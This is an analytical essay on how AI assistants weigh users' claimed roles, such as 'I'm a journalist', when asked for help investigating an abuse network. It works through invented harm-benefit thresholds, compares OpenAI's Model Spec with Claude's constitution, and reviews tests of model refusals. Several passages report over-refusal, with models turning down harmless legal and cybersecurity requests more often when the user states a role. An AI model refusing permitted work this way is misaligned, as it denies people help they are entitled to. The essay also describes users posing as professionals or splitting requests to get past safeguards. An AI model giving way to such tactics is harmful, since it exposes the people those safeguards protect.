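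Whether such a small change matters depends on what the user asks for. Suppose advice on preserving evidence has a B of 1 and an H of 0.5, because it helps an honest investigator and is only slightly useful to anyone else. The threshold is then 1/1.5, or 67%. Both 0.8% and the 1% without the claim are far below that, so the advice passes either way.

For a private home address, let B be 5 and H be 2,000, since the wrong person could use it to attack someone. The threshold is 5/2,005, or about 0.25%. Misuse rates of 1% and 0.8% both exceed it, so the assistant should withhold the address in either case. Giving it to all 599 claimants would produce 2,970 units of benefit and 10,000 of harm. Doubling H would lower the two thresholds to 50% and about 0.12%, but wouldn't change either decision.

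The address would pass only if L were about 4. For example, if 60% of honest senders claim a role, no more than about 15% of harmful senders can. If half the harmful senders make the claim, L can't exceed 2, even if every honest sender makes it. Because anyone can type the claim, L is very unlikely to be as high as 4.

The value of 5 for B may also be too high, because it assumes the address is right. Suppose a correct name and address give an honest investigator 10 units of benefit, but wrong ones do a stranger 100 units of harm. If one answer in ten is wrong, as with the names in the Hacker News test, B is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Helping is then worse than refusing even if every sender is honest, so whether the user is a journalist makes no difference.

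### When harmful senders learn that the claim works

If an assistant gives better answers to people who say they are journalists, harmful senders will eventually notice. The table shows what happens if all 10 harmful senders start claiming a role and the honest senders don't change their behavior.

| Senders | Honest | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim a role, before | 594 | 5 | 0.8% |
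| Claim no role, before | 396 | 5 | 1.2% |
| Claim a role, after | 594 | 10 | 1.7% |
| Claim no role, after | 396 | 0 | 0% |

L has fallen to 0.6, so the claim now counts slightly against the sender. But if an assistant treated it as a warning sign, harmful senders would stop making it, and it would become reassuring again. This cycle can settle only when both groups make the claim equally often. L is then 1, so the claim provides no evidence about who is harmful, and p stays at 1%. The claim can keep even its original L of 1.2 only if the assistant relies on it so little that nobody bothers to fake it.

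Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can enforce its truth. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) introduced the founding model, in which a well-informed sender communicates with a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges their information falls into. Cheap talk can be "babbling", which tells the receiver nothing, but it can be informative when the two sides' interests are sufficiently aligned (*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, 2026).

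An assistant can safely let a claimed role shape its answer, for example by making it more technical or explaining how to request comment. If a user says "I'm a parent" and asks what to do about a chat log on a child's phone, the assistant can write for a parent. A real parent's interests don't conflict with the assistant's aims here, and someone who lied gains only an answer meant for someone else. Letting the claim decide whether the user gets something dangerous is much riskier. A stalker who wants an address does have interests that conflict with the assistant's aims, so he will make any claim that gets him the address.

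### Detail used to cost something

Some messages are more convincing because they are hard to fake. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic account of these "costly signals". *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) explains that in a model of this kind, every worker could improve their chances of being hired by putting more effort into an application. But the effort is easier for able workers, so only they find it worthwhile, and employers can learn something about a worker's ability from the application.

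A detailed account of an investigation used to be some evidence that the investigation was real. A reporter could describe from memory how the story began, which documents support it and what remains unconfirmed, while a stalker would have had to invent all that and keep it consistent. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) models a sender who has one free channel and another in which misreporting has a downside for the sender. A job title resembles the first channel, and a detailed account resembles the second. As the downside shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. Language models have reduced the work of inventing a detailed account to a few seconds.

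Hiring data suggest that a signal can lose its value quickly. Galdin and Silbert studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers submitted a short written proposal and a bid of $30 to $250. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Afterwards, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the job.

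Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million bids from the months around April 2023, when the same platform introduced a tool that wrote cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, starting within a month. It also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters were which. Similarly, a reporter who carefully explains a project to an assistant could get no more credit than a liar who had a chatbot write their account.

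*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) describes a similar problem in a simple model of a professor who writes recommendation letters. When AI can write a strong letter, the chance that the employer takes such a letter into account falls from two thirds to one sixth. The professor is worse off too, because they have no way to promise not to use the AI.

An assistant may be even easier to mislead than an employer, because it seldom learns what someone did with an address. Employers find out whether the work got done, so they can notice when good letters stop predicting good workers.

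Employers on Freelancer.com responded by relying more on workers' reputation scores, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. An assistant that gave weight to a record of published articles would similarly favour staff reporters over a freelancer working on a first story.

Detail still has some value, because specific facts let the assistant give a better answer and some liars won't bother to supply them. But several pieces of evidence from one story count for less than they would from separate sources. If a title has an L of 1.2, and detail and consistency each have an L of 1.5, multiplying them gives 2.7. That is still too low for the address, and it's an overestimate, because a chatbot can supply all three at once.

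Inconsistency is more informative. If a user says the 40 messages came from a public group and later says they came from an ex-wife's phone, the assistant has good reason to be more careful. It should be slower to draw conclusions from a confused order of events, since a frightened parent or a survivor may tell a true story badly.

### What the user asks for

In most messages, the request itself is the strongest evidence. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about requests that could help either people defending computer systems or people attacking them. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different introductions, and all three models refused one and complied with the other. They propose judging a request by its technical content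 rather than its introduction, and considering how often legitimate users make such requests. A request that defenders rarely make is more likely to come from an attacker.

The same reasoning applies to investigations. Suppose that 1,000 people paste a chat log and ask for help, and that 10 of them are harmful. If 2% of the honest people and 40% of the harmful ones ask for a private home address, that is about 20 honest people and 4 harmful ones, so p is about 17% among those who ask. Asking for the address raises p by about 16 percentage points, whereas claiming a role changed it by less than a fifth of a point. These numbers are invented too, but the assumption behind them is plausible, because a stalker often needs only the address, while an honest investigator needs many things that don't involve anyone's home.

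The request also determines B and H, so a liar can't change them by telling a more convincing story. For example, a stalker who pretends to want advice on preserving evidence receives only that advice.

A user can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge. The assistant then has to judge the parts together, but it may not see the ones the user sent in another conversation.

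Linder and colleagues ignore stated intent in their assessment, which goes too far when the user admits to a harmful purpose. Few honest people say that they want an address in order to frighten someone, and a stalker gains nothing by saying it. If one honest sender in 1,000 said so as a joke, and one harmful sender in 10 said so in earnest, L would be 0.01 and p would jump from 1% to about 50%. An assistant can therefore give little weight to a reassuring claim and a lot of weight to a threat without being inconsistent.

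### When a follow-up question is worth asking

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows that testing before deciding on treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat above the upper one, without testing in either case, because the result wouldn't justify a different decision.

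The assistant shouldn't ask about someone's job before explaining how to preserve evidence, because it would give that advice whatever the answer. It also shouldn't ask for more background before refusing to provide an administrator's home address, because nothing a user can type is likely to be enough. Offering to reconsider would only give a liar another chance and waste an honest user's time.

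Finding where the user's photo of a house was taken could fall in between. If B is 3 and H is 400, the threshold is about 0.74%. For people who claim a role, p is 0.8%, which is slightly too high. An answer that honest senders give twice as often as harmful ones would lower p to about 0.4%, and the assistant could then help find the location. But this is unreliable, because a liar who guesses what the assistant wants to hear will give the same answer.

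Asking why the user needs the location is usually more useful. If they only want to know which police force to contact, the region may be enough. B might then fall to 2 and H to 10, which would raise the threshold to 17%. The assistant can give the region to everyone who would accept it, including those who are lying.

### Does a lie shift the blame?

One argument for trusting users is that a liar is responsible for the consequences of the lie. Askell and colleagues partly accept this, saying that when a user gives false context to get help, at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm shifts to them. They also consider a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to someone who then breaks in.

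Both judgements seem right, but they are about blame, and the threshold compares benefits and harms. A woman whose violent ex-partner has obtained her new address is in the same danger whether or not he lied to get it, so H is no lower when someone else deserves most of the blame.

The excuse is also weaker for a policy than for a single mistake. A clerk who falls for one good lie may fairly say there was no reason to doubt it. A company that decides how its assistant will answer 599 people, and expects about five of them to be harmful, can't claim to be surprised by those five. It accepted in advance that they would get the answer, even though it didn't know who they were. The lie still matters for judging the person who told it, and may matter to a court dividing liability.

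### Is this unfair to honest people?

An honest freelancer who can't get an address because a few other people might misuse it has a legitimate complaint. In the example, refusing all 1,000 senders deprives the 990 honest ones of 4,950 units of benefit. The refusal also prevents 20,000 units of harm, but that is little comfort to a reporter whose story depended on the address.

Medicine has the same difficulty. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance how a treatment will affect a particular patient, so doctors have to rely on data from groups. An assistant that made an exception for the honest freelancer would have to make it for everyone who sent the same words. The alternative to averages is to judge by something like tone or fluency, which would probably favour confident, well-educated writers over survivors and people writing in a second language.

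The assistant can limit the burden on honest people. It can refuse to provide the address without suggesting that the freelancer is lying, because it would refuse an honest reporter too, and it can still help with the evidence and the map. A newspaper or other organisation that can check identities may be able to give its own staff more help than an anonymous user gets. A real check turns what economists call cheap talk into verifiable disclosure, in which, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts it, people can withhold information but can't lie.

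### Nobody knows p

The most serious practical objection is that no one has measured p, and B and H are guesses too. This matters less for many requests. For example, advice on preserving evidence passes unless more than two thirds of senders are harmful, so an assistant can give it without a good estimate of p.

The address is a harder case. If only one sender in 1,000 were harmful (p = 0.1%), the rule would favour giving everyone the address, with 4,995 units of benefit against 2,000 of harm. Someone who thinks stalkers hardly ever use this cover story could therefore accept the arithmetic and still disagree with the refusal.

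But p also depends on the policy. An assistant known for handing out addresses would attract more people who want them for bad reasons, including some whom other assistants had refused. If two more harmful senders joined the 1,000, the harm would rise to 6,000 and exceed the benefit. An estimate of p made while the assistant refuses such requests would probably be too low once it starts granting them.

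H is uncertain in the same way. If the worst outcome is a murder, 400 times the benefit to a reporter may be far too low, and an H of 10,000 would lower the threshold to 0.05%. But if the address is already in a public company register, H may be close to zero.

Experts don't classify dual-use requests by formula alone. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity specialists each reviewed 300 requests and then discussed their disagreements, because the classification often depended on incomplete information about authorisation and on operational detail. The researchers kept only the requests on which all three agreed. An assistant also has to answer the disputed ones, and there the threshold can at least help identify the source of the disagreement. For example, two people may agree that giving out an address could get someone killed but disagree about how many of the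 people asking are stalkers.

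## What the published rules tell models to do

An AI company has to settle such disagreements, because its model must answer the freelancer one way or another. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how they want their models to decide. OpenAI's Model Spec consists mainly of rules, each with a rank that determines who may change it. Claude's constitution relies more on the model's judgement and sets only a few absolute limits. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the difference grew when OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026.

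OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, so the new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of the people a model's work affects. In the freelancer's case, that would include whoever lives in the house in the photo.

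Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in practice. The "red lines", a short list of harms that OpenAI's models must never facilitate, are unchanged and include child abuse and mass surveillance. The detailed rules below come from the October 2025 version unless a later change is mentioned. Most probably still hold, but the wording of any of them may have changed.

### Who can change a rule

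OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules come next, and OpenAI can vary them, for example by the user's age. Developers' instructions rank third, users' instructions fourth, and guidelines last. A model may drop a guideline if the context suggests that the user wants something else. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

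Most of the rules that matter to someone investigating an abuse network, including those on privacy, crime and sexual content involving children, are at root level. A newspaper that builds a research tool on an OpenAI model therefore can't switch them off for its reporters. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules in the new version are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

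Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new account of what root rules are for puts more weight on preventing breaches of the law and the exposure of private personal information, and less on preventing physical harm. He thinks this is a change for the worse. It may make little difference to a woman hiding from a former partner, since exposing her address would put her in physical danger.

Users can't argue a model out of a root rule either. OpenAI's examples of arguments a model should not accept include a warning that thousands of people will die unless it complies. A user who says that a child will be abused tonight unless the assistant supplies an address is making the same kind of argument. Another root rule requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but the assistant can do that by telling the user to call the police, who can find the address themselves. The 2026 version adds that a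 model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly, so an assistant that has refused to find an address shouldn't send another AI agent to look for it.

### What a stated purpose can change

OpenAI tells its models to assume best intentions. If some reasonable readings of a request are acceptable and others aren't, the model should choose an acceptable one and not judge the user. It should refuse only when a rule requires it to.

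In one of OpenAI's examples, the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should list common methods without explaining in detail how to carry them out. If someone asks how to get away with shoplifting, it should refuse. A thief could still learn something from the list by posing as a shopkeeper. OpenAI admits that this is "not ideal" but argues that withholding everything with a possible bad use would be impractical. It classes such deception as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and can act against the user's account.

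The user's claim to own a shop matters little in this example, because an assistant could safely give the same list to a security guard or a novelist. Similarly, an assistant can tell anyone which signs suggest that an adult is grooming a child, whether or not the user really works for a charity. But blaming the user for misusing an answer becomes a weaker excuse as the possible harm grows. Closing the user's account is a tolerable remedy after a thief has stolen a coat, but not after a stalker has found his victim.

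OpenAI says the model should never ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse, but a stated bad purpose can lead the model to refuse a question it would otherwise answer. For example, if a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, the model should give the formula for a sphere, perhaps with a safety note, without asking whether the user plans to build a bomb. If the user says they want to buy enough explosives for a bomb, the model should refuse to do even this simple geometry, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

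OpenAI doesn't forbid other kinds of question. According to Cornelißen, the 2026 version tells the model to state its assumptions or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake could have serious consequences. For example, an agent that normally pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. An assistant could likewise ask the freelancer whether they need the exact place or only the region. It should not ask whether they are really a journalist and then decide based on the answer.

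OpenAI's most direct comment on false identities is in a passage about politics. In its example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may give him general arguments and information relevant to his interests, but not persuasion tailored to him. If the model tailored persuasion to users who asked for it, OpenAI explains, anyone could get round the rule by "pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". OpenAI applies this reasoning only to political persuasion, but it would apply equally well to users who say they are journalists.

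### Private information, whatever the reason

Under OpenAI's privacy rule, the model must not supply private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Whether information is private depends partly on context. If a user in Toronto asks how to contact the mayor, the model should give the office telephone number and email address, and refusing would break the rules. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline.

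The model answer ends by inviting the user to explain why they want to reach the mayor, so that the assistant can suggest an official channel. This is consistent with the ban on asking about intent, because the assistant will not give the number either way and uses the reason only to suggest a better alternative.

In another example, closer to an investigator's request, a user who wants a business partnership with a company asks for its employees' emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. OpenAI counts both a flat refusal and an attempt to collect all this as mistakes. The model should decline to share the private details and suggest another way to approach the company. An assistant that answered all four of the freelancer's requests with "I can't help with that" would be making the first mistake.

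OpenAI classes sensitive personal data as restricted content, which the model should not supply "even for seemingly legitimate research or analysis purposes". This rule applies whether or not the assistant can verify a user's claimed role, so a reporter who proved their identity would still not receive a private person's home address.

This protects people whom the user has wrongly accused, because the assistant doesn't have to decide who is guilty. But it also gives the administrator of an abuse network the same protection as a woman who has moved away from a violent man. A reporter who has spent months proving who the administrator is could reasonably object. The reference to context may allow some exceptions. OpenAI lets the model list estate agents with their business contact details, and a name printed in a court judgment is arguably no more private than those details.

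OpenAI makes one large exception, for material that the user supplies. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should make it. OpenAI reasons that reformatting adds very little risk because the user already has the information, and that many other tools could do the same. It mentions content moderation as a legitimate use. The model may translate, summarise or classify the material, but may not fill in missing parts or fetch restricted content from a link.

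This reasoning is convincing for a directory but less so for a large archive of private messages, because of the mosaic effect. A summary of 10,000 messages could reveal where one woman goes every Tuesday, even if the user had never noticed. OpenAI's comparison with other tools fits spell-checking much better than it fits this kind of analysis.

The 2026 version adds a safeguard for information that moves between settings. In Cornelißen's example, a woman tells the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, which must not reveal the pregnancy. The same principle would protect a survivor who tells an assistant what happened to them and then asks for a letter to a landlord. The model should also keep what a user has said separate from what it has inferred. A note that someone is a reporter is weaker still if the model guessed it from their questions about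 court files.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy and the changed bank details both fit this complaint, since hardly anyone would argue for the other answer. Such examples can still show a model what a rule means, though not where it stops applying. A harder example would be a survivor who asks for a letter warning the parents at a school about a named teacher. The letter might ruin an innocent man if it includes the teacher's name, but leaving the name out might endanger children.

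### How Claude's constitution treats a claimed role

Anthropic asks Claude to weigh values including privacy, freedom from undue surveillance, access to information and the safety of vulnerable people, rather than giving it a flat rule on private information like OpenAI's. These values can conflict when someone asks about an abuse network, and Anthropic doesn't rank them.

According to the published rules, Claude usually can't verify what people say about themselves, but it should still consider their stated reasons, because these can make an innocent explanation more or less likely. For example, Claude might give more latitude to someone asking about the maximum dose of a medicine if it has good evidence that the person is a doctor. It should remember that people also pose as doctors to get around a model's limits.

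Claude has to decide how much evidence counts as "good". A hospital's system prompt stating that all users are clinicians would probably be enough, but a user's statement alone usually wouldn't be. A freelancer who names an editor and describes three published articles falls somewhere in between. Careful people could disagree about that case, and the same model could judge it differently in separate conversations.

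Imagining everyone who might send the same message can lead to very different answers. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but say it can help with others even if most senders mean harm. They also ask Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect, and how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available. The harm from revealing a home address is hard to reverse, while advice on saving a chat log raises little concern on nearly all of these factors.

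Anthropic is equally clear that refusing has downsides. It warns Claude not to assume bad intent on thin evidence, cite unlikely harms, or lecture people who haven't asked for it. An assistant would fail this standard if it refused to explain how to preserve evidence because the subject was child abuse.

Askell and colleagues shift part of the blame to a user who lies. They also hold that Claude has behaved reasonably if it relied on a sensible reading of what it knew at the time. When someone asks for a private address, a sensible reading includes the possibility that they are a stalker.

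Under the constitution, a claimed profession also affects how Claude should help, apart from any question of access. When Claude helps a journalist, it should handle sources and check facts as an exemplary journalist would. With the freelancer, Claude might ask what evidence connects a username to a particular man and point out that two of the sources are really one. Someone who has lied about being a reporter gains nothing dangerous from this.

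### What an operator can unlock

Anthropic lets operators change many of Claude's defaults within its usage policies. An operator can restrict or expand what Claude does, or give users more trust than usual, up to the operator's own level. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but the more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets.

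A newspaper could therefore tell Claude that everyone using its internal tool is a staff reporter whose work an editor reviews. This should make Claude more willing to help with tasks such as working out where a photo was taken. The newspaper's statement carries more weight than an anonymous user's because the newspaper has accepted Anthropic's policies and Anthropic can hold it to them. A lone developer could write the same statement, however. Claude should be more suspicious of an instruction that loosens its restrictions than of one that asks for more caution. It should also give no extra trust to text in a user's message just because the text is presented as coming from the operator.

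Under OpenAI's rules, the same newspaper has less influence. It can change the tone, the subject matter and many defaults, but not the privacy rule, which is at root level. Even if the newspaper told the model that every user is a vetted reporter, none of them would be entitled to a private person's address. A vetted newsroom might reasonably find this too strict, but the rule also prevents a developer from getting such addresses by inventing a newsroom, which is a considerable advantage of OpenAI's approach.

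### Limits that apply to everyone

Both companies prohibit sexual content involving children without exception. Anthropic includes the production of CSAM among its hard constraints, a short list of things that Claude must never do, whatever an operator or user says. Claude should not weigh these constraints against possible benefits. It may admit that an argument for crossing one is interesting and still decline.

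OpenAI bans sexual content involving minors, whether real or fictional, and the exception for user-supplied material doesn't apply. The model may still discuss abuse in a factual, non-graphic way, including a survivor's account, so a survivor can get help with a statement to the police. A content moderator who pastes a sexual message about a child can probably get a general explanation of what it is about, but not a translation that reproduces it. Some honest moderators would therefore need a specialised tool for that work.

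Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants its model to hunt offenders. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue the goal of enforcing law or morality, and gives vigilantism and whistleblowing as examples. In another example, a user is frightened because someone is hanging around outside their home at night. The model should tell the user to call the emergency services, but it would overstep by contacting the police itself. Anthropic's hard constraints likewise limit Claude's own actions and don't give it a mission to stop other people. Askell and colleagues also want Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation.

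This restraint makes sense because a model that reads 40 selected messages and reports the senders to the police could repeat the hunters' mistakes across thousands of conversations. The drawback is that a model might recognise real abuse and tell only the user, who might be the abuser. OpenAI partly deals with this outside the model. It monitors conversations automatically and, after a human review, may refer a case to the police if someone faces an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

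The ban on vigilantism applies to the model and doesn't settle how it should treat a human vigilante. If a vigilante asks for a suspect's address, the privacy rule applies. If they already have the name and want help with a livestream, the 2026 text's example of an angry email that the sender might later regret provides some guidance. The model can point out what the user may be overlooking, such as the chance that they have the wrong man, but should not treat its prediction of their regret as their decision. This works well when a rash decision would mainly hurt the user, but it is inadequate for a livestream, which would also hurt the suspect's family, who had no say in it.

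### Usage policies

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the service, not how the model should answer. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid compiling, monitoring or profiling others' private information without authorisation. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids tracking someone's location or communications without consent. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids tracking or monitoring people without consent, and xAI's policy of January 2025 forbids violating a person's privacy. All four companies prohibit the sexual exploitation of children.

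Taken literally, some of these bans would cover ordinary investigative reporting, because members of an abuse network won't authorise a reporter's file on them. The freelancer might therefore break OpenAI's usage policies by keeping a table that OpenAI's model was right to make from the freelancer's messages. Google addresses this problem most openly, saying it may allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. The other companies can use discretion in enforcing their bans, but a freelancer can't know in advance how they will use it.

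Banning certain uses also doesn't control what the model tells users. xAI's policy already banned users from violating people's privacy when Grok gave out home addresses in Futurism's test.

### The freelancer's request under both documents

None of the examples above involves an abuse network, so the answers in this table come from applying the general rules to the invented request.

| Part of the request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
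|---|---|---|
| (a) Map of contacts | Help, using only the messages supplied | Help |
| (b) Preserving evidence | Help, with a short note on legal advice | Help |
| (c) Location of the house | No specific rule; the privacy rule probably applies | No specific rule; weigh the risk and any operator context |
| (d) Name and home address | Refuse the address for any reason; the name depends on context | Weigh the risk; refuse an anonymous user |

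The map transforms material that the user already has. The model can show that one account replied to another 11 times. If it adds that the two people are probably brothers, it is inferring something the user didn't supply, and OpenAI's exception no longer clearly applies. Claude would have to consider how much harm the inference could do. Both approaches favour a map that uses only usernames and keeps to what the messages show.

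Both documents readily allow advice on evidence. OpenAI wants the model to give legal information without replacing a lawyer, and to say briefly that it isn't one. This guidance is a developer-level default, so a newspaper with its own lawyers could switch the reminder off.

The documents offer the least guidance on the photo. OpenAI's exception for transforming material the user supplied doesn't seem to cover locating it, because the location would be new information that the model worked out from its own knowledge of buildings and landscapes. Whether the location is private depends on the picture, since locating a house may reveal where someone lives but locating a beach would not. Under either document, the assistant could still name the region. A newspaper's system prompt could give Claude reason to go further, but it could not override OpenAI's privacy rule.

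If an anonymous user asks for the administrator's address, both documents lead to a refusal. If a newspaper vouched for the reporter, OpenAI's rule would still exclude the address, while Claude could take the newspaper's assurance into account. But the reporter would still not need the address to ask for comment, so the two models might well give the same answer.

Whether to name the administrator is a harder question. OpenAI lists the spread of inaccurate, damaging information about a person through social media among the risks of its models, which is a good reason not to guess who is behind a username. But if the administrator has already been convicted under his real name and the judgment gives his username, repeating the judgment would expose very little, and refusing would withhold a public court record from a reporter. Neither document clearly settles how much of this the assistant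 may look up itself.

These are the answers the companies want, but their models may give different ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) have released tests to measure how closely they follow it.

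## How models respond in tests when a user states a role

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to help with harmless requests, whoever is asking. But in tests, a stated role can make a model less helpful. Researchers put harmless questions to four small models, and three of the models refused more often when the user claimed to be a lawyer.

### How researchers score refusals

A full test measures both the share of harmful requests that a model answers and the share of legitimate requests that it refuses, known as over-refusal. Both rates are needed to judge a model, because one that refused everything would never answer a harmful request.

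The table gives invented results for four versions of a model, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 legitimate requests.

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 |
| More cautious | 3 | 25 |
| More trusting of stated roles | 18 | 4 |
| Better at telling requests apart | 4 | 5 |

The more cautious version improves the first rate but worsens the second, because it refuses more requests without being better at recognising harmful ones. The trusting version does the reverse, because people with harmful requests can state a role too. Only the last version improves both rates, which researchers call a Pareto improvement.

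Fewer than half of real users are harmful, so it is easy to underestimate how many honest people a cautious model would refuse. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 senders are harmful. The original version would help one of them and refuse 99 honest people. The cautious version would help 0.3 harmful senders on average and refuse about 248 honest people. The added caution would therefore prevent less than one harmful answer on average, while refusing about 149 more honest people.

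With the invented values used earlier for a home address, refusing is worthwhile because it avoids 1,400 units of harm and loses about 740 of benefit. Refusing to give advice on preserving evidence makes no sense, because it avoids 0.35 units of harm and loses about 149 of benefit. A single refusal rate for all requests therefore can't show whether a model is too cautious.

To measure what a role does, researchers also have to send the same requests with and without it.

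### Stating a profession can increase refusals

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested how a user's stated role affects refusals. The study used 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, 200 each on violence, sex, harm, unethical conduct and crime. It tested four small models that a law office could run on its own computers. The user gave no role, claimed to be a defence lawyer, or claimed to work for a national supreme court. The study identified refusals using another language model and a list of typical refusal phrases.

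Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus refused 2 to 20 times more often when the user stated either legal role. The supreme court role usually had the larger effect. Gemma and Apertus refused more after these polite claims than after a prompt written to override their safeguards. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts when the user gave no role, and the roles made little difference.

The effect also depended on the language. Averaged over the five topics, the supreme court role raised Apertus's refusals from 1.6% to 25% in French, but only from 2% to 3.8% in German. There is no obvious safety reason to refuse a lawyer so much more often in French than in German.

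The team then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. In English, Llama refused 18.8% of them without a role and 69% with the supreme court role, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost none either way. Of the controlled experiments, this one is the most similar to abuse investigation, because reporters and charity analysts also have to summarise court records of violent and sexual crimes. A newsroom that runs a small model to keep its files private should test it on such records, with and without a sentence stating the user's role.

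*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in larger but older models. Its 2,390 prompts came from a competition in which student teams defended computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The researchers identified refusals by matching phrases typical of them, and also counted evasive or very general answers as refusals.

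The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation (for example, that the user was on the defending team) and 11.6% of the rest. These rates imply that only about 140 prompts mentioned it. Students may also have mentioned it mainly in requests that sounded dangerous, which the models would have refused more often anyway.

To check this, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from refused prompts, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claims themselves contributed to the refusals. But if they retried only the refused prompts, some of the fall could be chance, since a model may answer a prompt on a second attempt after refusing it the first time.

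Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may draw the model's attention to how sensitive the request is, or the model may have learned that people trying to get round its safeguards often claim to have permission. Neither experiment shows which is right. In both cases the reaction is too strong, because the claim shouldn't matter for a harmless question.

Both teams used only legitimate requests, so they measured how often models wrongly refuse but not how often they wrongly help. A model that answered every dangerous question would therefore look as sensible as Qwen 3 does in Kucherenko and colleagues' results.

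### Personal details can matter too

A model may also react to details about the user that are unrelated to their job. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) describes tests of GPT-3.5, which refused requests for censored information more often when the user claimed to be a woman rather than a man. Its refusals also varied with the user's favourite sports team, apparently because it inferred political views from the team. GPT-3.5 is outdated, so these results are mainly useful for deciding what to test for.

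A newer experiment, *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), gave AI agents the same tasks with no information about the user, with a short biography, and with a biography that disclosed a mental health condition. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks with no user information, 38.1% with the short biography, and 46% with the disclosure. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 11.4%, 13.1% and 15.9%. Most of the models also refused harmful tasks more often, so the extra information mostly made them more cautious rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

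The tasks were not about investigating abuse, but the result is worrying because a survivor who asks for help with a timeline might get less help if they mention post-traumatic stress.

### What the companies' own tests show

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports both error rates. The test prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model both without a system prompt, as a developer might use it, and with the standard instructions from its consumer site, claude.ai.

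| Model | Setting | Harmful requests handled badly | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | 5.33% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | claude.ai | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | No system prompt | 3.66% | 0.09% |
| Opus 5 | claude.ai | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | No system prompt | 3.33% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | claude.ai | 0.80% | 1.54% |

On claude.ai, all three models handled harmful requests better and refused slightly more harmless ones. This is a good trade-off, particularly for Fable 5.1. The refusal rates for harmless prompts are so low that the prompts may have been too easy. They are also far below the 46% in the agent experiment, which used an older model and other tasks, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of a model's general refusal rate.

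Anthropic's child safety tests are closer to the subject of abuse networks. On single requests, Fable 5.1 made almost no mistakes of either kind. In longer conversations, another Claude model played a user with a set persona and aims. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of these conversations (±6 percentage points) without a system prompt and in 100% on claude.ai.

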